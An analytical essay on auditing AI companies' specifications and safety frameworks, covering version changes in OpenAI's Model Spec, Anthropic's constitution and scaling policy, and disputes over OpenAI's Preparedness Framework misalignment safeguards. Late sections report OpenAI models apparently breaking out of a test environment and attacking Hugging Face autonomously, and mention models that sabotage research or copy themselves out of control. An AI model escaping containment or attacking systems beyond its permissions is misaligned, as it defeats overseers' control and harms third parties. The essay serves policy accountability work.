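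In the October rewrite, OpenAI moved a principle called "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Under the principle, an agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf) should limit and disclose irreversible effects. The move lets users explicitly override the principle in conversation, which nobody can do with a root-level rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but cites an analysis by Anthropic's Claude Opus model that found no functional difference, given what users could already do.

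*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes how Anthropic's January constitution generally shifted from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, but also added hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. A single answer that helps someone make such a weapon is a failure, whatever the model's reasons. Where principles replaced rules, auditing became harder, because two graders can usually agree on whether a model broke a specific rule but may well differ on whether it applied a principle sensibly.

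### Three dates and three questions

Each response has three relevant texts, and a grade against each answers a different question.

| Text | What the grade shows |
|---|---|
| Used in training | Whether training produced the behaviour the company wanted |
| Public when the company released the model | Whether the company released a model that matched its public description |
| Public when the model responded | Whether users could rely on the description at the time |

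OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, when the December 2025 version of its model specification was current. The August version followed 40 days later, and the October version ten weeks after that. OpenAI plans to retire the model from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' release notes. By then, people will have used the model under three public versions of the specification in less than six months.

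An outsider can find the public texts in an archive but generally cannot tell which text the company used in training. It may be older than the one public at release, or it may be an unpublished draft. OpenAI describes much of its work on the Spec as translating existing internal work into simpler language, so a model can also change before the Spec does. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, but did not expand the Spec's guidance on mental health until 27 October. Someone who tested the model between those dates would have graded it against a text without the new guidance.

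The training text matters even more directly for Claude, because Anthropic uses the constitution itself to generate training data and rank responses. An auditor would need the exact draft and the dates Anthropic used it to find out whether that training worked. If Anthropic refuses to provide them, the auditor can still report on the two public texts but should leave open whether the training worked.

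OpenAI's three-month horizon is a rough guide to how long lag remains a good explanation for a model's departures from the specification. OpenAI had said to expect departures from the October text in November, but it will need another explanation if a model released next summer departs from that text in the same way.

### The same responses under two versions

Suppose a company releases an agent on 1 September 2026 under OpenAI's August text, and an auditor samples 100 of its responses on 5 November, when the October text is public. In 60 of the tasks, the user gives no instruction about side effects, and in the other 40, the user tells the agent not to spend time limiting or reporting them. The side effects are minor enough that no other rule applies.

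| Response | Number | August text | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, and the agent limits and reports side effects | 54 | Pass | Pass |
| No instruction, and the agent does not | 6 | Fail | Fail |
| User waives the principle, and the agent follows the user | 30 | Fail | Pass |
| User waives the principle, and the agent limits and reports anyway | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| Pass rate | | 64% | 84% |

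The pass rate rises by 20 points although the model has not changed. Of the 100 verdicts, 30 change from fail to pass and 10 change from pass to fail. An auditor who published only the two percentages would leave out the 10 new failures, in which the agent ignored users' instructions.

The agent seems fairly compliant under the October text alone, but it failed more than a third of the tests under the stricter rule that was published when the company released it. If the company had trained the agent on a draft of the October text, the 30 responses that followed the user would count as training successes, though the public could not have known this in September.

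All of this assumes that the August text forbade users to waive the principle. If the Claude Opus analysis is right and users could already waive it, the 30 responses pass under both versions, the 10 fail under both, and the pass rate stays at 84%. Before drawing conclusions from the difference, the auditor therefore has to decide whether the edit changed the rule or only its wording.

The October text also has a root-level rule that affects how auditors write tests. The model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. An agent now fails if it deletes files carelessly because it guessed that it was in a test, even if the exercise was described as a simulation.

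### Studies of how well models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic audit of models against their own providers' published specifications. It generated 2,360 prompts from the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, collected responses from 16 models and used language models to judge them. It found significant gaps in adherence, though OpenAI's models tended to do better on statements about avoiding judgemental refusals and presenting varied political opinions. The study appeared in September 2025, before Anthropic's present constitution, so its results for Anthropic do not measure adherence to that document.

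A company can also get a low score because its text is unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real use to build scenarios in which a model had to trade one value off against another. The scenarios that produced the most disagreement among models often pointed to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI could remove such a failure by rewriting a paragraph, which would improve the score without changing the model.

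OpenAI's own study has the clearest version problem. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a seven-point scale, using the Spec and a short rubric. A median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
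| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe do not name the version they used, but the public version in March 2026 dated from December 2025. Every model before GPT-5.3 is older than that. Guo and Wolfe expected some of the improvement to come from changes in the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models, and OpenAI calls this effect small without giving a figure. The company had given the same caveat a year earlier in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, when it compared its models with its best system of May 2024.

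The scores give some support to the view that the effect is small. GPT-5 Thinking came out in the summer of 2025, before three revisions of the Spec, yet it scored higher than both later models. If scores depended mainly on how recent a model was, the later models should have scored higher. But GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have favored answers like its own, so I would not rely on its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking.

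Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested the effect of model age more directly. They extracted rules from eleven documents, including the December 2025 Model Spec and Claude's constitution, and wrote four prompts for each usable rule, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge. They classed a rule as a hard constraint if its source used words such as "must" or "shall", a broader category than Anthropic's own list of hard constraints.

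GPT-4o violated OpenAI's hard constraints on 58 of 160 prompts (36%) and broke 71% of these rules at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated the constitution on none of 88 prompts, and a Claude Sonnet model violated it on 3 of 87. The GPT-4o snapshot was sixteen months older than the Spec, so Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which was four months newer. They used two of the four prompts per rule. GPT-5.5 violated the rules on 31.7% of these prompts, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22.0% and 23.2% for the two Claude models.

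A model released after the text still broke nearly a third of the hard constraints, so age cannot explain the whole shortfall. The ten-point improvement is also not a clean measure of lag, because GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its release date. The choice of judge made a larger difference. On a re-graded subset, GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% across three judges. The extraction also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which inflates the number of violations.

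### Whether the results would survive a new version

Neither Guo and Wolfe nor Rhodes and Singer graded the same responses under two versions of one specification, but both could do so without much extra work. Guo and Wolfe put the Spec in the grader's instructions, so they could substitute an archived version, although they would also have to revise the rubrics. Rhodes and Singer stored every response and re-graded many of them with new judges, so they could also re-grade them against a different version. Rules that exist in only one version would need separate treatment, because the old prompts may not test them.

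The large differences between models would probably remain under the October Spec. Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old one in practice, and its red-line principles have not changed. The exact percentages are much less likely to stay the same. Guo and Wolfe advise readers to compare models section by section instead of relying on absolute scores, but OpenAI has since rearranged the sections and dropped most of the style rules, so even those comparisons will not carry over directly.

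A new text can also be easier to follow. Rhodes and Singer found that three models whose makers wrote neither document all scored higher on Claude's constitution than on the Model Spec, by 8.1, 8.4 and 12.3 points. An auditor could likewise test unrelated models on two versions of one specification. If those models also gain eight points under the new version, a similar gain for the company's own model is weak evidence about its training. However, the gaps for the three models varied by about four points, so this method cannot settle small differences.

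### Several models, silent updates and hidden instructions

AI companies usually have several models in service at once. In March 2026, ChatGPT offered GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking could be switched to GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but kept it available to businesses through its API, the interface for other companies' software. A finding about "OpenAI's models" would need to name the models and products covered, and any average across models should be weighted by how much people use each one. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. If a specification does not cover a specialised model, an auditor should report that the model has no published specification of its own rather than fail it under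 that text.

Companies also change models without renaming them. On 29 October 2026, the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and Go plans. According to Releasebot, the change on the Plus and Pro plans applied only to the model that takes over when a user reaches the GPT-6 message limit. A Plus subscriber could therefore get both behaviours in one afternoon. Some changes last only days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week, after its monitoring detected more flagged content, so a test at the end of the month would have missed the update.

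Rhodes and Singer avoided this problem by testing dated snapshots, which stay fixed. That works for the API, but the results may not describe what ChatGPT users received. For a consumer product, an auditor needs responses sampled throughout the period, along with the date, subscription plan and settings for each response and the company's internal record of which model produced it.

Hidden instructions can also change the verdict on a response. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test cases, an operator has told the model to reply with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three. Replying with one is correct, but a grader who saw only the user's message would mark it as a failure. OpenAI changes such instructions itself. In January 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt. A test through the API might not include that prompt.

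The version of a specification that an auditor applies can change what evidence the audit needs. No instruction from a user or an application's operator can excuse a response that breaks a root-level rule, so the auditor can record a failure without seeing the rest of the conversation. If a response departs from a default that others may override, the auditor needs the full instructions before reaching a verdict. OpenAI's October change turned the side-effects principle from a root-level rule into an overridable default, so an auditor who could once have graded those responses from the output alone now has to request the hidden instructions.

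## Telling a clarification from a changed commitment

When a company calls a policy edit a clarification, it is claiming that the policy always required the same thing. If that is true, an auditor can treat the old and new wording as one rule. Otherwise, the auditor has to split the audit period at the date of the edit, as with any other change. The company has an interest in the answer, so the auditor should not rely on its description of the edit.

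An amendment changes what a policy requires. A clarification changes the wording but leaves the requirements as they were. An interpretation is a decision about what the existing wording means, and it can settle a case without changing the text. For example, xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The text had not changed, but under this explanation the rule covered fewer models.

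### A test for auditors

An auditor can check a supposed clarification in three steps:

1. Establish what the old text required, as an informed reader would have understood it while it was in force.
2. List the cases that the old and new texts decide differently.
3. Check whether any of those cases arose during the audit period.

The informed reader knows the field and has read the whole document and anything the company published to explain it, but has not seen the company's internal papers and does not know what happened later. To find cases where the two texts give different results, the auditor can take each condition that the company added, removed or reworded and look for a situation that satisfies one wording but not the other. If such a situation is possible, the edit is an amendment; otherwise, it is a clarification. An amendment affects the findings only if the situation actually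 arose.

Some of Anthropic's edits are clearly clarifications under this test. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one threshold has the heading "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". By version 3.4, Anthropic had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but the definition of the systems it covers is the same, so the same models would cross it under either name. Version 3.1 also added that Anthropic might pause development when the policy does not require a delay. This was a clarification too, because a duty to delay in some situations never prevented Anthropic from delaying in others.

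A less clear example comes from the changelog for version 3.4, where Anthropic says the new version "clarifies" that several outside reviewers can each review different sections of a Risk Report. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would share "the Risk Report" with one or more reviewers, who would judge, among other things, whether it contained enough information to assess the risks. An informed reader would probably have expected at least one reviewer to see the whole report. Suppose Anthropic had sent the chapter on biological weapons to one reviewer in June and the chapter on misaligned models to another. Version 3.4 allows this, but the earlier wording seems not to. The edit is therefore better classed as a small amendment, and it would matter to an audit only if Anthropic had split a required review before 8 July.

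### Who decides what a policy means

Anthropic requires board approval and public notice for a change to its policy, but not for an interpretation of it. Version 2.2 of the policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret only passages that were unintentionally ambiguous. The officer's current duty of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" has no such limit.

An auditor does not have to accept the officer's interpretation, even though staff must follow it. The auditor should check whether the policy's text can be read that way. If it cannot, the officer has in effect amended the policy without the board. If it can, the interpretation deserves more weight when the officer adopted it before a particular release depended on it and applied it consistently afterwards. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to record changes in a changelog but does not require a similar record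 of interpretations. An auditor should therefore ask for a dated record of each interpretation, including the readings the officer considered and any pending decision that depended on it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI had to interpret a disputed passage in February 2026, it announced its reading in a note to a technical report but did not say who had decided on it.

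### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's indicator tests. For example, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

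A table in the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" in place "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability. They protect against a model that works against its developers, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of their control.

OpenAI was already using the model internally and had been monitoring that use for five months. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not be used to step in and prevent harm. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, in which it would argue that its protections are sufficient.

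In a note at the end of the same section, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cybersecurity capability alone was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, and it promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

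The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards its own framework required. The group argued that this broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

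Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The company said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that its internal experts had confirmed this result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the documents looked ambiguous. He objected that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

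### What the framework required

The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, but in the column that describes risks rather than the adjacent column that lists safeguards. The risk column gives two dangers for High cybersecurity capability: outsiders could carry out more attacks, and models with long-range autonomy could bypass OpenAI's own monitoring and restrictions.

This layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The heading of the safeguards column includes the term "risk-specific", and safeguards against misalignment make sense mainly as a response to the danger of autonomous models. The entry for High biological capability mentions no such danger and requires no such safeguards.

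On the other hand, the disputed line already contains one condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", and the drafters could have added autonomy as another but did not. Someone who checked the safeguards column to see what OpenAI had to do would have concluded that High cybersecurity capability was enough to require the safeguards.

Another passage, under "Long-range Autonomy", is less helpful because it is ambiguous. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked area, which could mean every High model or only High models that also have long-range autonomy. The entry for models that undermine safeguards opens with the same words but refers to "the discovered capability", which suggests that these responses apply only once the relevant capability has appeared.

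The critics' reading is more natural, though OpenAI's is possible. The two readings give different results for a model that has High cybersecurity capability and is in large-scale internal use but lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had that combination of capabilities and did not argue that the model's internal use was too small to count, so the finding depends on which reading the auditor adopts. On the public text alone, an auditor should find that the safeguards were required and that OpenAI did not have them in place.

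In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz considers the passage unambiguous and reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the company's explanation unconvincing. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI might have been in breach even under its own interpretation. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, so by the same logic it should have assumed long-range autonomy unless it could rule that out. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies.

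The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one outside test, CyScenarioBench. But OpenAI described the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. An auditor who accepted OpenAI's interpretation should report that the company had not established whether the condition applied. The tests do not support a finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

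### The renewed dispute in July

The February dispute ended without a public ruling. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's work, points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a company releases a model.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

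This case was different. Under either reading, the safeguards are required when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy and its internal deployment is large-scale. OpenAI's clarification therefore could not excuse a failure to have them in July. The attack also does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because that model was earlier and less capable.

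The attack also raised a new question of interpretation about whether the models had reached Critical. One definition of that level requires a model to develop attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the models, but acknowledged that the phrase might require them to exploit more severe flaws than those used against Hugging Face. Even if it does, they might still meet the framework's alternative definition, which requires a model to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from only a high-level goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

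California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Its introduction focuses on the Hugging Face attack and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A court might examine what those policies required, but it could also decide the case on other questions, such as whether OpenAI misled the public about its testing. The clearer wording that OpenAI promised in February still seems to be pending.

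### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since introducing it in version 3.0. It described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", but acknowledged that the new wording of this threshold involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its underlying intent. A substantive change is an amendment even if it brings the text closer to the original intent. An auditor would have to compare the two wordings case by case, because Anthropic's description does not identify which cases changed.

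Since version 3.1, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automated research. Version 3.4 changed only the definition of dramatic acceleration.

Version 3.1 required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires it to be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, without such help. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely. If Anthropic thought there was a one-in-five chance of further acceleration, that might have met the old condition but would not meet the new one.

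Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate with a measure that combines growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If the normal rate is ninefold growth a year, doubling it means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Suppose ninefold was also the fastest sustained growth before AI contributed much to research. A chip shortage then slows the field, and Anthropic would expect only threefold growth a year without AI's help. Doubling that slower rate means ninefold growth a year.

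| Actual growth in one year | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 27-fold | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 81-fold | Crossed | Crossed |

The table assumes that the threshold's other conditions hold in every case. The first row is close to an example in Anthropic's changelog, where progress is constant or slowing but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count, reasoning that other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution and progress would continue at the same pace. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

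Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold. Version 3.1 defined dramatic acceleration by comparison with the rate expected without AI, so it covered this case. Anthropic could argue that version 3.1 already excluded it, because constant progress is not acceleration in the ordinary sense, but an informed reader would have applied the stated definition. Anthropic accurately wrote in its changelog that the update "revises" the threshold.

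The second row shows why an auditor should compare the texts themselves instead of relying on the changelog. In its explanation, Anthropic mentions only constant or slowing progress. In this row, progress is 50% faster than the previous record but still falls short of the new threshold.

The version 3.1 wording applied for 97 days, from 2 April to 7 July. To tell whether the change affected a decision, an auditor would need any estimates Anthropic made in that period of how fast AI was progressing and how fast it would have progressed without AI's help. If those estimates met the old definition, Anthropic's models were "highly capable" under the policy at the time, and the auditor would have to check whether Anthropic met the duties on outside review and delay that apply to such models.

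### Reading ambiguous text

Auditors can interpret ambiguous text against the interests of the company that wrote it. Contract law has a similar rule, *contra proferentem*. The company could have written more clearly, and the public had no say in the wording. Because the company also decides when to resolve an ambiguity, it could otherwise leave a passage vague until it knew which reading it needed. The Midas Project raised the same concern when it complained that OpenAI should have clarified its framework before the release.

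The drawback of a strict rule is that a company can protect itself by promising less. Mowshowitz, though highly critical of OpenAI, worries that enforcing SB 53 in this case would punish the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A strict rule could also turn a drafting mistake into a duty that nobody intended and that does little for safety.

Auditors could instead give weight to what the drafters intended, if that intent was documented. The drafters know which danger a safeguard was meant to address, and staff may have been working towards that purpose all along. But outsiders relied on the published text and could not see the drafters' notes. The drafters may also have disagreed with each other, and a company under criticism can pick out the documents that help it.

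An auditor should use documented intent only to choose between readings that an informed outsider could reasonably have held. If the text is clear, a private memo cannot change its meaning. If the text is ambiguous, the company should have to produce evidence of its intent from before the dispute, and without that evidence the auditor should adopt the stricter reading. This gives companies a reason to keep good drafting records without letting them rewrite a public promise in private. Even when the evidence supports the company's reading, the auditor should report that the published text suggested something else.

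For GPT-5.3-Codex, the useful evidence would date from before OpenAI knew how the model had performed on its cybersecurity tests.

| Evidence | Would support OpenAI | Would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and comments from before 15 April 2025 | The drafters discussed these safeguards only for autonomous models | The drafters considered an autonomy condition and left it out |
| Papers used to approve the framework | The summary gave both conditions | The summary gave only High cybersecurity capability |
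| Plans for internal monitoring in late 2025 | Staff tied the safeguards to a future test of autonomy | Staff expected to need them for the first High cybersecurity model |
| Messages about the ambiguity | Someone raised it before the test results | Nobody raised it until the results were in |

The auditor should search these records directly and check their dates and edit histories, instead of accepting a selection from the company. A memo written in February 2026 about what the drafters meant in April 2025 would be weak evidence, even if its author was sincere.

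OpenAI's treatment of earlier models could also help an auditor tell a clarification from a changed commitment. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. If it wrote a misalignment safeguards report for that model without asking whether the model had long-range autonomy, it was reading the framework's autonomy passage much as its critics might. If it wrote no report, that would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have believed that none was due or might have missed the requirement.

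## Thresholds and deadlines rewritten when they are about to bind or have been missed

A company that thinks a rule is wrong can change it openly, without arguing that the old wording meant something else. The timing may still look bad, for example if the company raises a threshold just as a model approaches it, or moves a deadline soon after missing it.

The company might apply a new definition to earlier conduct, relax a rule shortly before it would bind, or relax a rule after breaking it. Only the first is strictly retroactive, and an auditor should refuse to apply the new definition that way. A relaxed rule is valid from the day it takes effect, whatever the company's motive, so the auditor has to apply it to later conduct and report the circumstances of the change separately.

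### One threshold and three amendments

Suppose a policy requires stronger security before staff widely use any model that completes at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. A new model completes 55% of the attacks on 10 June, and staff start using it on 12 June without the extra security. The company raises the threshold to 70%, and the auditor's finding depends on when and how it does so.

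| How the company raises the threshold | Kind of change | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 June, before the test | Relaxed before it would bind | No breach |
| On 1 July, for later conduct only | Relaxed after a breach | Breach from 12 to 30 June |
| On 1 July, while reporting that the model never crossed the threshold | Retroactive redefinition | The same breach, plus an inaccurate report |

Retroactive redefinition is troubling because it falsifies the record by hiding a breach. It is acceptable to rescore the June result under the new threshold to decide what security the model needs in July, as long as the June breach stays on record.

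A company that relaxes a rule just before it binds hasn't violated the rule, but this may be the most serious change for safety. A threshold requires little of a company while its models are far below it. If the company raises the threshold whenever a model comes close, it gets years of credit for a commitment that never constrains it.

Relaxing a rule after a breach leaves the breach on record, but the same conduct will pass later audits, so the company's results will improve even if its behaviour does not. Staff may also conclude that they can get a deadline extended by missing it. However, a company may not discover that a rule is unworkable until it has tried and failed to follow it.

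In February, OpenAI announced how it interpreted its misalignment safeguards, when it was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. If an auditor found that this interpretation departed from the published text, it would have much the same effect as a retroactive redefinition.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic published its review of its own compliance with version 1.0 on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect. Two of the four shortfalls it found involved elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do.

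| Shortfall under version 1.0 | Anthropic's explanation | What version 2.0 did to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finished its latest evaluations 3 days after the three-month interval ended | The extra time allowed better elicitation | Extended the interval to six months and clarified how to measure it |
| Replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tests better measured tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Clarified the ambiguity and stopped requiring the board to approve specific tests in advance |
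| Left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low | Replaced some specific requirements with a duty to match the effort expected of attackers |
| Did not design the tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer for further scaling | Its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence | Dropped the fixed buffer and asked for informal estimates |

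The missing techniques were simple, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An attacker would probably use both, so leaving them out could still be a shortfall under version 2.0. Anthropic said it had begun tracking these gaps systematically.

Anthropic measured the three-day delay against the old interval rather than redefining it retroactively, and reported the delay even though it considered the interval's definition ambiguous. It could have published the six-month rule without mentioning the delay, and outsiders might never have found out.

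However, Anthropic added three months when a one-week grace period would have covered the three-day delay. The extension therefore has to be justified by Anthropic's other argument in the changelog, that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. That is plausible, and an auditor could check it by looking for complaints from the testing teams from before the missed deadline.

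Readers also learned of the missed deadline on the day it stopped applying, so outsiders had no chance to press Anthropic to keep the rule and meet it next time. Anthropic itself judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. An outside auditor might have agreed about the tracking but questioned the need for flexibility.

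Version 2.0 also loosened rules unrelated to the four shortfalls. Under version 1.0, a model able to replicate itself and adapt autonomously would have required stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic had set the original threshold while it was still working out the threats, and now believed that the abilities described there did not need ASL-3 protection. Version 2.0 also removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, and the changelog lists this removal under a heading that begins with "Clarified".

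Version 2.0 also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. An auditor who looked only at the rules Anthropic had broken would miss this addition and judge the rewrite too harshly.

### Two changes before Anthropic activated ASL-3

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed those protections, though it had not established that the model did.

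The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who had them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Before the amendment, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees acting under a government's direction or pressure. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

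Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. But an employee with such access who decided to steal the weights for money would have been in scope on 13 May but not on 14 May. The edit was therefore an amendment that excluded from the standard some of the people best placed to steal the weights.

The changelog gives a reason for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the main danger was a model sabotaging Anthropic's work from inside the company, which does not require stealing the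 weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its own requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He also doubted that the change was minor, because outsiders could not tell how many employees had the relevant access. "Quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic published the new version with a redline and a dated note. The complaint about timing is stronger. Anthropic's reasons concern how weapons threats and sabotage work and do not depend on Opus 4's test results, so the company could have given them in 2024.

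The argument about weapons also has a gap. One employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give many people a model without safeguards, the outcome Anthropic feared. The company might reply that such a theft is unlikely, but the case for the exclusion would then depend on a probability estimate it did not publish.

An auditor reviewing Anthropic's security on 22 May 2025 would have to apply version 2.2, but would learn more by checking whether the security in place that day also met version 2.1. If it did, the amendment made no practical difference. If it didn't, then without the amendment Anthropic would have had to delay the release or break its policy.

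Anthropic had earlier dropped another safeguard against late changes, its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, the ASL-4 tests would have been due by the time it had ASL-3 models. In the changelog for version 2.1, which took effect 52 days before the ASL-3 activation, Anthropic said it had decided not to maintain the promise because dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

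The new commitment is a sensible way to keep the list up to date, but it doesn't serve the same purpose as defining a test in advance. If the company defines the test before it has a model near the threshold, it can't easily fit the test to that model's results. Under the new commitment, the review starts when the safeguards change, which is when the company has the most to gain from a lenient threshold. Anthropic's shorter note about version 2.1 on its policy page mentions the new commitment but not the promise it replaced.

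### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes High capabilities, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, from Critical capabilities, which create a new kind of risk "with no ready precedent". Models with High capabilities need safeguards against misuse before release, and those with Critical capabilities also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

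OpenAI's framework has two definitions of a Critical model in cybersecurity, and a model needs to meet only one of them. The first covers exploiting previously unknown flaws, and the second covers novel attacks by a model given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

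OpenAI had not written its Critical standard when it promised the halt in April 2025. The halt would end once OpenAI had specified the standard, and OpenAI would decide whether the specification was good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls even the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice. A Critical standard written in a similar style would have the same problem.

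The promise was first tested in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack did not reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

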